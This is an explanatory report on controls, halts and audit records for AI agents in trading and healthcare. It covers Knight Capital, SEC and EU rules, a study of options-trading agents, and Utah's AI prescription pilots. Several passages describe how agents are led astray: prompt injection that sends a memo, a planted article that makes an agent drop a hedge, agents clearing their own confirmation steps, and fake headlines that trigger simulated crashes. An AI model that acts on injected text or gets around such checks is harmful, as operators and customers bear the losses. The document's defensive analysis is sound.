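The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August for organisations that build or run agents, including brokers, hospitals and law firms. It plans to replace this with formal guidance. The advice starts with deciding how much an agent may do without a person and strengthening the controls accordingly (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). The NCSC says an operator should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. It also wants outside parties to be able to identify whose agent is contacting them, Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports. For example, a broker that receives 40 identical orders would then know whom to call.

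The October guide, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), has a narrower audience. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they "may also apply" to firms that deploy such agents. The practices include mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and a written policy that software can enforce automatically in defined scenarios.

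The guide's central term is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. Unauthorised financial transactions are one of its examples, so the repeated options orders might qualify. But NIST, NSA and CISA count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. If a planted sentence led the documents agent to email the settlement memo, the law firm would have a serious incident that falls outside this definition. The TechRadar article, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects to this exclusion. It also criticises the guide's list of layers to monitor for omitting identities and access tokens, through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells security services to such firms, but the point about tokens is sound, because a token may keep working after the agent's program has stopped.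 The guide does recommend revoking credentials after an incident. The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, expects the guide's practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a firm acted reasonably, even though they are voluntary.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article sets no time limit and doesn't mention actions already sent. The duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, although JetStream claimed in its announcement that the Act "now requires" a safe halt. If the medication agent counts as high-risk, switching it off won't be enough to put it in a safe state, because somebody has to take over the unsigned proposals.

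IT Brew reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, targets developers of the most powerful AI systems, not the firms that use them.

### Conditions for a restart

Restarting can also cause damage. In an outage that OpenAI describes, a circuit breaker had paused part of the software that assigns computing capacity to models, but other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and took several model servers out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. A trading desk could have the same problem if its traders keep sending requests while the options agent is down. Before a restart, staff should empty the queue and ask traders which requests they still want at the current price.

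Staff should also know what caused the fault, but this isn't always possible because re-running the model may not reproduce it. If they can't find the cause, the desk needs a control that prevents the harm regardless, such as a rule that blocks a second order for the same instruction. One useful test, included in National Law Review's summary of the October guide, is to replay the incident and verify that the new controls would have caught it. The desk can do this with the recorded calls, without running the model.

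After a halt, the outcome of every earlier action needs to be known. A trading agent should start a new conversation, so that it doesn't carry over an earlier misreading, and take the desk's current position from the broker's records. A hospital's purchasing agent shouldn't resume paying a supplier if it is still unknown whether an earlier payment to that supplier went through.

Lower limits are sensible when work first resumes, because a few days without a fault are weak evidence that it has been fixed. Suppose the fault appears in one session out of 100. Even if nobody has fixed it, there is a 37% chance that the next 100 sessions will run without it. After 300 clean sessions, that chance is about 5%. The desk could hold every order for approval until it reaches 300 clean sessions, then restore the normal limits in stages.

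A named person should make the decision to restart and record the risk that remains. Under the October guide, senior leaders should first be satisfied with that risk, and staff should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. When the agent is part of a vendor's product, the vendor and the customer may both believe the decision is theirs, so the contract should state who decides.

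Halts and restarts will not go smoothly if staff first try them during a real incident. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills. A trading desk could set an agent looping against the broker's test system and measure the time from the first wrong order to the last. It should take both times from the broker's records, because a dashboard may show that the agent has stopped while orders are still arriving. The drill should include the restart, so that staff also practise reconciling orders and finding the person who can approve restarting the agent.

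## Order limits, records and halts in trading

On 1 August 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital had to stop a runaway program without a procedure for doing so. Its order router, the software that passes orders to exchanges, had received 212 small customer orders and sent out more than four million of its own, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013). In 45 minutes it traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC announced a $12 million penalty in 2013.

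The router contained no AI, but like the options agent that sent its order 40 times, it kept sending orders because it didn't register that its earlier ones had gone through.

### Which control was missing at each step

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and in 2005 engineers moved the counter elsewhere in the code. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server the switch started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when a customer's order was complete. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement order, describes these events.

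| What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|
| 2005: engineers move the share counter | A check: nobody retested the old function, which was still on the servers |
| Late July 2012: a technician misses the eighth server | A check: nobody reviewed the installation |
| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m.: an internal system sends staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | An alert: Knight hadn't designed these emails as warnings, and nobody acted on them |
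| 9:30 a.m.: the eighth server starts sending orders without end | A check: nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Unwanted shares pile up in an account with a $2 million limit | A check: the limit had no connection to any control that could refuse orders |
| Senior staff notice the position on a monitoring screen | An alert: the screen gave no warnings, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
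| Engineers look for the fault while the router keeps trading | A halt: nothing stopped the router when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance covered when to disconnect it |
| Engineers remove the new code from the seven healthy servers | An incident procedure: the removal started the old function on those servers too |

Knight's $2 million limit could not block orders. The firm built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, a limit that blocked orders would have stopped the router within about a second. Elsewhere at Knight, some strategies in one trading group shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. The router capped prices at 9.5% from the market, but the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 orders had.

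Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A trading desk would repeat this mistake if it responded to the 40 duplicate orders by adding a rule that covered only XYZ puts.

### The US market access rule

The SEC brought the Knight case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it had adopted in 2010 and had never enforced before. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so under the broker's identity. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires controls "reasonably designed" to do several things before an order enters the market:

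- reject orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- reject orders outside appropriate limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period
- reject orders that appear to be duplicates
- block orders from unauthorised people, and orders in securities that a person may not trade

Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades.

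The options desk's limit of 100 contracts per order is a size limit of this kind, and its limit of $50,000 in ten minutes covers a short period. Neither is enough without a firm-wide threshold that includes orders still waiting at the exchange. Knight's position limits did not include them. If four of the agent's $12,000 orders are waiting, a limit based on completed trades would leave out all four, although the desk may be about to spend $48,000.

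The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". If the options desk belongs to a hedge fund that trades through a broker, the broker can't count the fund's wrapper as its own control, however good it is, because the fund could change the limits. A broker's own agent must not be able to edit its limits either. A broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, under a written contract, but it remains responsible for the result.

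Each year the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the SEC counted this as a violation. The Lean 4 design described earlier is presented as satisfying the market access rule, but a proof that one trade is permitted does not provide the annual review or the certification.

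Although the rule doesn't mention a kill switch, the SEC faulted Knight for giving its engineers no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### What the EU requires

The EU's counterpart, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, is more specific. It applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading, which EU law defines as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. An options agent that sends its own orders probably meets this definition, but one that drafts every order for a trader to judge may not.

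Under European Commission rules, a trading firm's software must apply price limits, maximum order values and volumes, and a maximum number of messages before an order goes out. Orders count towards the limits as soon as the firm sends them. After a strategy has been executed a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. With a limit of three, this legally required circuit breaker would have stopped the options agent long before its 40th order.

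A firm may override a pre-trade block, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must verify the trade and a designated person must authorise it. Software that lets the requesting trader click past the warning wouldn't meet this standard.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and independent risk staff must both monitor it in real time while it is trading. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, whereas Knight's emails accumulated for an hour and a half.

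The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. The function can't reverse completed trades. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

National supervisors have not applied these requirements uniformly. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ran a joint exercise with them on pre-trade controls in 2024. It then published non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), to align their practices on testing, governance and outsourcing. The guidance distinguishes hard blocks, which refuse an order, from soft blocks, which warn someone first. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks are recommended. For an AI agent,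 a soft block is useful only if the warning goes to a person, because a model may simply confirm the order and continue.

### Unalterable storage or a complete audit trail

Under SEC Rule 17a-4, US brokers must also keep order tickets for three years and the daily record of trades for six. Both must be easy to access for the first two years. Until 2023, electronic records had to be in storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Brokers can now choose a system with a complete audit trail instead. It must record every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, and be able to re-create the original record.

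In the earlier example, Chen approved her own order and someone later changed the approver's name to Ruiz. Unalterable storage prevents that edit. The audit-trail system may allow it, but still keeps the words "Approved by Chen" and the name of whoever changed them. A hash chain doesn't satisfy either option by itself, because it can't prevent an edit or restore the original text.

Neither option lets a broker delete a required record early, so the wrapper has to redact any passwords before it writes one.

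The required order records cover matters such as terms, times and accounts, and were not designed to capture prompts, model versions or the documents a model has read. A broker that keeps only the required fields might comply and still be unable to explain why its agent placed an order. The broker must also keep a written description of its risk controls, and Knight's description left out entire trading desks. When an agent's rules change every week, the broker should generate this description from the rules themselves, because otherwise it will soon be out of date.

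### What options agents can reach today

Many brokers now let customers connect their own agents. Robinhood, a US broker with about 27 million funded customers, now lets all its US customers use agents to trade options. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026) examines what such agents can do and what stops them.

The researchers ran six searches on GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and found 765 projects. After filtering by keyword and reading what remained, they judged 215 to be options agents. The field is very young. Of the 215, 129 appeared in the two weeks around one programming competition, and 161 had no stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

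They then scored 26 systems on 18 safeguards. The systems were all eight broker interfaces they found, two academic designs, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and nine less popular projects chosen for variety. A safeguard got full marks if the documentation or code showed that something outside the model enforced it, and partial marks if it depended on the model following instructions, was optional, or the agent could clear it.

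Of the 26 systems, 22 could place orders. Ten of those 22 had a pre-trade limit outside the model, and 17 could trade without a person approving each order. Thirteen could incur unbounded losses. None of the 26 authenticated the sources of the text it read or checked market data against an independent feed.

Selling options can lead to an unbounded loss. The desk's agent buys puts, so it can lose only what it paid for them. But the seller of a call (an option to buy shares at a fixed price) must supply the shares however high their price has risen. If the seller has neither the shares nor another option to cover the obligation, the loss has no limit. Wang and Saxena recall a fund that sold uncovered natural-gas options in 2018. After prices jumped by 18%, the fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

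The broker interfaces differ considerably:

| Interface | Must the customer approve each order? | Loss that the documented design allows | Notable detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKX | No | Unbounded | The order tool posts straight to the exchange |
| Public | No | Unbounded | Only the format of an opening sale is checked |
| Webull | No | Unbounded | Size controls exist in the code, but option orders never reach them |
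| tastytrade | No | Unbounded, if the account allows uncovered sales | The agent can clear the confirmation step itself |
| Interactive Brokers (IBKR) | Yes | Unbounded, if the customer approves | The agent drafts and the customer submits |
| TradeStation | Yes | Unbounded, if the customer approves | The agent inherits all the account's permissions |
| Alpaca | No | Limited | The brokerage rejects every uncovered sale |
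| Robinhood | Only if the customer keeps approval on | Limited | Agents trade in a separate account with spending limits |

The confirmation step at tastytrade is weaker than it looks because the agent completes both parts of it. Before placing an order, the agent must request a dry run, which sends nothing to the market. The server returns a token that the agent must present within 60 seconds to place the real order. This catches an agent that changes the order between the two calls, but not one that has misunderstood its instructions or is following someone else's. Wang and Saxena recommend a confirmation that is tied to the exact order, shows the maximum loss and is sent through a channel the agent can't control.

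These scores cover only public documentation and code as they stood on one date. A broker gets no credit for an undocumented safeguard, while a documented one counts even if a firm has switched it off. The study also assumes the most permissive settings a system offers. One person scored the first group of systems, and a language model helped score the 13 added later. The researchers don't report how often a second person would have agreed. The study excludes private trading firms, whose controls may be much better or worse.

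The count of ten systems with a limit is also generous, because the definition includes mandatory human approval as well as caps on size or loss. IBKR and TradeStation qualify through approval. tastytrade is the third broker interface with full marks, which seems to contradict the study's scoring rule, since the study describes its only built-in gate as one the agent can clear. The finding that no system verifies its inputs depends less on such judgements, though the study could have missed an undocumented check.

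### How a missing leg passes a size limit

In Wang and Saxena's main example, an agent intends to sell a put with a strike price of $100 and buy one with a strike price of $95. Each option is called a leg, and together they form a spread. The agent collects a net $1 a share and keeps it if the share price stays above $100. If the price collapses, the agent has to buy shares at $100 but can sell them at $95. Its greatest loss is therefore $5 − $1 = $4 a share, or $400 for each pair of 100-share contracts.

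Now suppose the agent reads an article that describes the bought put as a drag on returns. This is true in most months, because the protection usually expires worthless. The agent drops that leg and sells the $100 put alone. If the share price falls to zero, the loss is (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900, about 25 times as much. (The example keeps the income at $1. In practice the agent would also save the cost of the second put. If the first put sold for $3 and the second would have cost $2, the loss would be $9,700.)

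The agent still expects the price to hold up, and it still uses the right tool. A filter that looks for false statements or planted commands finds nothing wrong with the article. The desk's ordinary limits don't help either, as an order ten times this size shows:

| Check | Ten spreads | Ten sold puts with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 contracts per order | Allowed (20 contracts) | Allowed (10 contracts) |
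| At most $50,000 spent in ten minutes | Allowed (the desk receives $1,000) | Allowed (the desk receives $1,000) |
| Price close to the market | Allowed | Allowed |
| No second order for one instruction | Allowed | Allowed |
| Maximum loss of $5,000 per order | Allowed ($4,000) | Refused ($99,000) |

The dangerous order has fewer contracts than the other one. A cap on the value of the shares involved wouldn't distinguish them, because the sold puts cover the same 1,000 shares in both. A human reviewer might also miss the difference, because the approval screen shows a routine sale that brings in money.

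The maximum-loss check needs no judgement about the article. If all the options expire on the same day, the result at expiry changes in a straight line between one strike price and the next. The worst case must therefore lie at a share price of zero, at one of the strikes, or at an unlimited price. The software works through these in turn:

1. It calculates the result at zero and at each strike. For the spread, the results are −$4 a share at zero, −$4 at $95 and +$1 at $100. For the sold put alone, they are −$99, −$4 and +$1.
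2. It takes the worst result and multiplies it by the number of shares.
3. If the account has sold more calls than its shares and bought calls can cover, the loss has no limit and the software refuses the order.

At $95 the two positions give the same result, so a test that considers only modest falls would treat them as equally safe.

The calculation has to cover the account as it would stand after the order. An agent that already holds the spread could later sell its $95 puts, which looks like an ordinary closing trade but leaves the other leg unprotected. That leg is also unprotected if the exchange fills the sale but not the purchase, which one of the open-source projects avoids by sending both legs as a single order. The software must calculate the maximum loss from the order itself, because an attacker could falsify a figure supplied by a tool. The desk needs a limit on total risk as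 well, or the agent could send 20 permitted orders that each risk $4,000. Of the 22 systems that can trade, only four calculate and enforce a maximum loss before entry.

Wang and Saxena also recommend that brokers bar agents from uncovered sales, as Alpaca and Robinhood do. A ban would remove the unlimited losses but wouldn't necessarily prevent what happens in their example. Both brokers allow cash-secured puts, in which the account sets aside enough money to buy the shares. An account with $10,000 to spare for each contract could still sell the $100 put alone and lose up to $9,900. So a broker needs the maximum-loss check as well as the ban.

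### What academic designs leave out

Developers of trading agents often start from published research, which mostly concerns shares. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, September 2026) assessed 15 academic designs. None of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None combined a check on where a piece of news came from with confirmation from a second source. Seven designs had published code, but none of it enforced a position limit or an automatic exit from losing positions independently of the model. The code for four of the seven also lacked a component that the paper or documentation described, which in one case was the agent responsible for risk.

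As released, none of the seven could place an order, so some of these omissions are normal for a research prototype, but they matter once someone connects it to a broker. The ratings are also debatable. When the researchers had a language model repeat the assessment, 53% of its individual judgements differed from theirs. They take this as a sign that the work still needs human experts.

The same study tested what happens when many agents react alike. The researchers gave three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a holding in one stock and a fake headline. All three sold everything, and did so again when given the hoax press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved like these models, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. In another simulation, without an attack,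 400 agents sold because prices were falling, which deepened a fall the size of the 2010 "flash crash" from 9.2% to 17.3%.

Newer versions of these model families already exist, and real traders vary far more than 400 copies of the same behaviour do. The simulation is a reason to worry about shared models and news feeds, but it can't predict the size of a real crash.

### A firm's halt and an exchange's halt

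A firm's halt stops only its own orders, while an exchange's halt stops everyone's. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (European Commission, 2017) requires trading venues to have mechanisms to manage volatility and policies for suspending a member's access, and it requires members to operate their own kill function.

In the United States, trading stops across the market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13%, although neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. Market-wide halts occurred on four days in March 2020. A separate mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down, pauses trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds.

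Market-wide halts and single-stock pauses don't replace the firm's own breaker. Knight's orders contributed to moves of more than 10% in 37 stocks but didn't cause a market-wide halt. An options agent could lose its owner's entire account without moving the index. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the single-stock pause didn't start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline, possibly because a fall can end in under 15 seconds. A control that froze the agents' orders without input from the model prevented the crashes, as did hard loss limits outside the model.

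A trading halt at an exchange can also cause an agent to malfunction. If the options agent receives an error because trading has paused, it may treat its order as failed and send it again. Some of those orders could then trade when the market reopens. The wrapper should therefore receive the exchange's status directly and refuse new orders during a pause.

### Whether to sell automatically

A halt leaves the firm with whatever positions the agent has taken. Having the circuit breaker close them all at once is not necessarily safer, because that is another automatic trading decision, made just after the firm has learned that the agent was wrong.

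The sale may depend on the same bad information. If a fake headline has pushed the price down, a program that sells as the price falls turns a temporary fall into a permanent loss. Options also tend to have a wide gap between buying and selling prices, so a forced sale can be expensive even in a calm market. If many firms use the same trigger, their sales push the price down further, as the 400 simulated agents' sales did.

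A halt isn't always safe either. The desk that bought 2,000 puts by mistake can lose no more than the $480,000 it paid, so it can take an hour to decide what to do. A desk that has sold uncovered calls may lose more every minute it waits. If its account falls below the required deposit, its broker may also close the position, even if the desk wants to keep it.

The best first response is probably to block new orders and cancel pending ones, then let an authorised trader place only orders that reduce the maximum loss. This often doesn't require selling everything. For example, if the agent left out the $95 put, the trader can buy it. If the put now costs $1.50 a share more than when the agent omitted it, buying it reduces the maximum loss from $9,900 to $550 per contract, compared with the planned $400. A firm could automate a purchase like this for cases it has tested, with a cap on the price.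 The US and EU rules described above require firms to reject or cancel orders, but neither requires them to liquidate positions automatically.

### What supervisors expect of agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC, discussed AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, and take so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where a person should intervene and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. The report created no new obligations and left each firm to choose its own limits.

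FINRA's Rule 2360 requires brokers to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading after considering the customer's experience and finances, but it leaves a gap when the customer connects an agent. The agent often inherits the customer's approval, although nobody has assessed the software. Wang and Saxena propose that brokers give the agent its own, lower approval level, which none of its tool calls could raise. In 2021, FINRA took action against Robinhood for using "option account approval bots" to approve customers with too little human supervision.

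In mid-2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and in June Democrats on a US House committee put 13 questions to the SEC's chair about herding and correlated trades by AI agents. A single broker can't fully answer such questions because it sees only its own customers' orders. But it can add up the orders that all its customers' agents send in the same stock, and slow them down when too many arrive on the same side at once. Many firms may have to start with more basic controls. In a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, which Wang and Saxena cite, 72% of US banks had no kill switch for their AI models or no protocol for reporting failures.

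## Patient records, medication orders and halts in healthcare

The established uses of AI in healthcare mostly leave the last step to a person. In slides for a state board, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, lists benefits already available to clinicians, including taking notes from conversations during visits, answering questions from published evidence, and drafting paperwork. Prior authorisation requests, which ask an insurer to agree to pay before treatment starts, count as such paperwork if staff check and send the form.

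Software that acts on treatment is still mostly in trials. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported in October that Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health had signed agreements with the state to test AI tools and report their findings. Utah is also testing systems that renew prescriptions.

Scheduling carries less obvious risks. Amazon has published a sample agent that can fetch a patient's record, search immunisations, list free appointments and book one. Its gateway lets a signed-in patient fetch a record only if the patient number in the call matches the one in the sign-in token. In Amazon's test, an adult patient received their own record and was refused a child's. This check correctly blocks strangers, but it would also block the child's mother, so a clinic would need an additional rule for guardians. The booking tool takes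 only a date, so the gateway can't use the arguments to check whose appointment is being booked.

Another of Amazon's rules is meant to allow appointment searches only between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Its code refuses a request if the hour is below 9 or above 21. The hour is still 21 at 9:59 p.m., so the code allows searches until 10 p.m.

### One order for an 18 kg child

Suppose the medication agent proposes intravenous acetaminophen (paracetamol) for a four-year-old who weighs 18 kg. The US-labelled dose for children aged 2 to 12 is 15 mg/kg every six hours, up to 75 mg/kg a day. The British National Formulary for Children lists the same single dose at this weight, but a lower daily maximum of 60 mg/kg. The correct dose is 18 × 15 = 270 mg, but the agent adds a zero and proposes 2,700 mg.

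| Check | What the wrapper compares | 270 mg | 2,700 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right patient | Patient in the call and patient whose chart is open | Pass | Pass |
| Open encounter | Whether the child is currently in the hospital's care | Pass | Pass |
| User's role | Whether the signed-in physician may prescribe here | Pass | Pass |
| Allergy | The drug and the child's allergy list, which must have loaded | Pass | Pass |
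| Interaction | The drug and the child's current medicines | Pass | Pass |
| Single dose | At most 15 mg/kg | Pass (15) | Deny (150) |
| Daily total, four doses | At most 60 mg/kg | Pass (60) | Deny (600) |

An adult ceiling of 1,000 mg would also stop the 2,700 mg order, but it would allow 810 mg, three times the correct dose. The ceiling therefore has to depend on weight, so it will be wrong if the recorded weight is wrong. If a nurse weighs the child in pounds and enters 40 in a field for kilograms, the agent proposes 40 × 15 = 600 mg. The wrapper calculates 15 mg/kg and allows the order, although the child would receive 33 mg/kg. Comparing the new weight with the child's age and last recorded weight would catch this error.

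An order can pass every rule and still be wrong if the chart is accurate but incomplete. Suppose the child's father gave him a full dose of acetaminophen syrup an hour earlier. The chart lists no recent dose, so the order for 270 mg passes all seven checks. A physician reviewing the agent's proposal would miss the earlier dose unless they also asked the father what the child had taken.

Long-term prescriptions have the same weakness. Drug Topics (2026) reported a pharmacist's objection that the AI in Utah's pilot can't measure blood pressure when it renews lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. A renewal can therefore have the right drug, dose and patient even though the treatment no longer works.

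### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions since the winter of 2025–26. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed in October 2025 despite being titled a draft. The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it and it is on an approved list of about 190 drugs. It may not start a patient on a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

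A patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the prescription label or bottle. The software checks that the name matches and queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over. Otherwise the AI asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests.

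Ordinary code can enforce the drug list and the name match, but the clinical questions depend heavily on what the patient remembers and chooses to disclose. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that nobody alerts the original prescriber to a renewal, although Doctronic sends the data to Surescripts, where connected record systems can find it.

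The signed agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among those 250, the true rate of dangerous renewals in the group could still be about 1.2%. The 250 may also include few prescriptions for the group's riskiest drug. The original list put flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, in the same class as common blood-pressure tablets.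 Utah later removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache medicines.

Monthly sampling often misses rare errors. If five of 1,000 renewals in a month are dangerous, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all of them. With a 5% sample, the chance is 77%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed everything. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information on the other six. A second physician reviewed those six and approved all but about two. Physicians thought nine of the 28 escalations were too cautious.

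The published rate of 97% is biased in the system's favor because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. The second physician reviewed only the renewals the first had objected to, so the second review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A mistake that the first physician missed would count as agreement. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The company's other headline figure, a 99.2% match with physicians' treatment plans, comes from 500 urgent-care consultations, which are a different task from renewals.

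After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no reports of serious safety incidents and said the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. An outside security test had found possible weaknesses under adversarial use, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users.

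Physicians objected to the pilot anyway. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) and kept the pilot running. The board and the AI office now have a joint working group.

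Every prescription renewal carries a physician's name, even when no physician has read it. The agreement protects that physician from state discipline for relying on the AI, as long as the physician doesn't deal directly with the patient, but patients can still sue. Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the agreement unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures someone, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

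Utah's later pilots cover more kinds of treatment. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's pilot renews psychiatric prescriptions and hands patients over to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania or pregnancy. August AI's pilot covers maintenance medicines for stable adults, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October, goes further and issues new prescriptions, but only for eight topical acne medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews.

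### US law on access and logs

The main federal rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). They bind most hospitals, clinics and insurers, and the vendors that handle patient data for them. Four requirements in the regulations bear directly on a wrapper:

| Requirement | Text of the rule, in brief | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Only people and "software programs" with access rights may reach electronic patient data | The hospital must grant the agent its own rights |
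| Unique identification | Each user has a name or number that allows tracking | Staff and agents shouldn't share an account |
| Audit controls | Mechanisms must "record and examine" activity in systems with patient data | Collecting logs that nobody examines isn't enough |
| Minimum necessary | The organisation makes reasonable efforts to limit data to what the purpose needs | The agent shouldn't load a whole chart by default |

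The minimum-necessary standard doesn't apply when one provider discloses data to another for treatment, or requests it for that purpose. It also doesn't apply to disclosures to the patient, uses the patient has authorised, disclosures to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for enforcement, or anything the law requires. The treatment exception doesn't cover every internal use, so a hospital still has to decide which staff need which data, and should do the same for its agents. An agent that asks another hospital for a child's allergy history falls under the exception. If the same agent sends the child's data to an insurer for prior authorisation, the purpose is payment, so it should send only what the insurer needs.

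HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain documents for six years, including their security policies and records of the actions and assessments it requires them to document. It doesn't set a retention period for every raw log entry. State law usually governs how long a provider keeps a patient's chart. A hospital that relies on agent logs to explain a treatment decision should probably keep those logs for as long as it keeps the chart.

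In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule. It would make encryption mandatory, along with most other safeguards that organisations can currently replace with a reasonable alternative. It would also require multi-factor sign-in, an inventory of technology, and plans to restore critical systems within 72 hours. The existing requirements apply unless HHS adopts the proposal in a final rule.

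The log entry for the acetaminophen order is patient data because it must include the child's record number, weight, drug, dose and allergies. Even a refusal such as "denied: penicillin allergy" discloses a medical fact. Deleting the child's name doesn't make the entry anonymous under HIPAA's standard list of identifiers, which also includes record numbers and every part of a date tied to the patient except the year. Without exact times, the audit trail couldn't be used to work out when the child received a dose.

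Utah's agreement with Doctronic deals with this by requiring the company to log every decision point but remove identifying information from the sample cases in its monthly reports. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that the reports need de-identification or other safeguards. However, the agreement exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient.

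### Audit events and provenance in FHIR

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the common standard for exchanging health records, divides a record into units called resources. The resource for a drug order is MedicationRequest. Its intent can be set to "proposal" for the agent's draft and "order" for the version the physician signs, so other software can tell them apart.

Two further resources record what happened. An AuditEvent describes an action or an attempt, and the system that receives a request often creates it. A Provenance resource explains where a piece of data came from, and the application that wrote the data usually supplies it. For the child's order they would look roughly like this:

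| Question | AuditEvent | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| What does it describe? | The attempt to create the order | The order that now exists |
| Who was involved? | The agent, and the physician who made the request | The agent as author, acting on the physician's behalf |
| What else does it link to? | The patient and the order | The weight and allergy list that the agent used |
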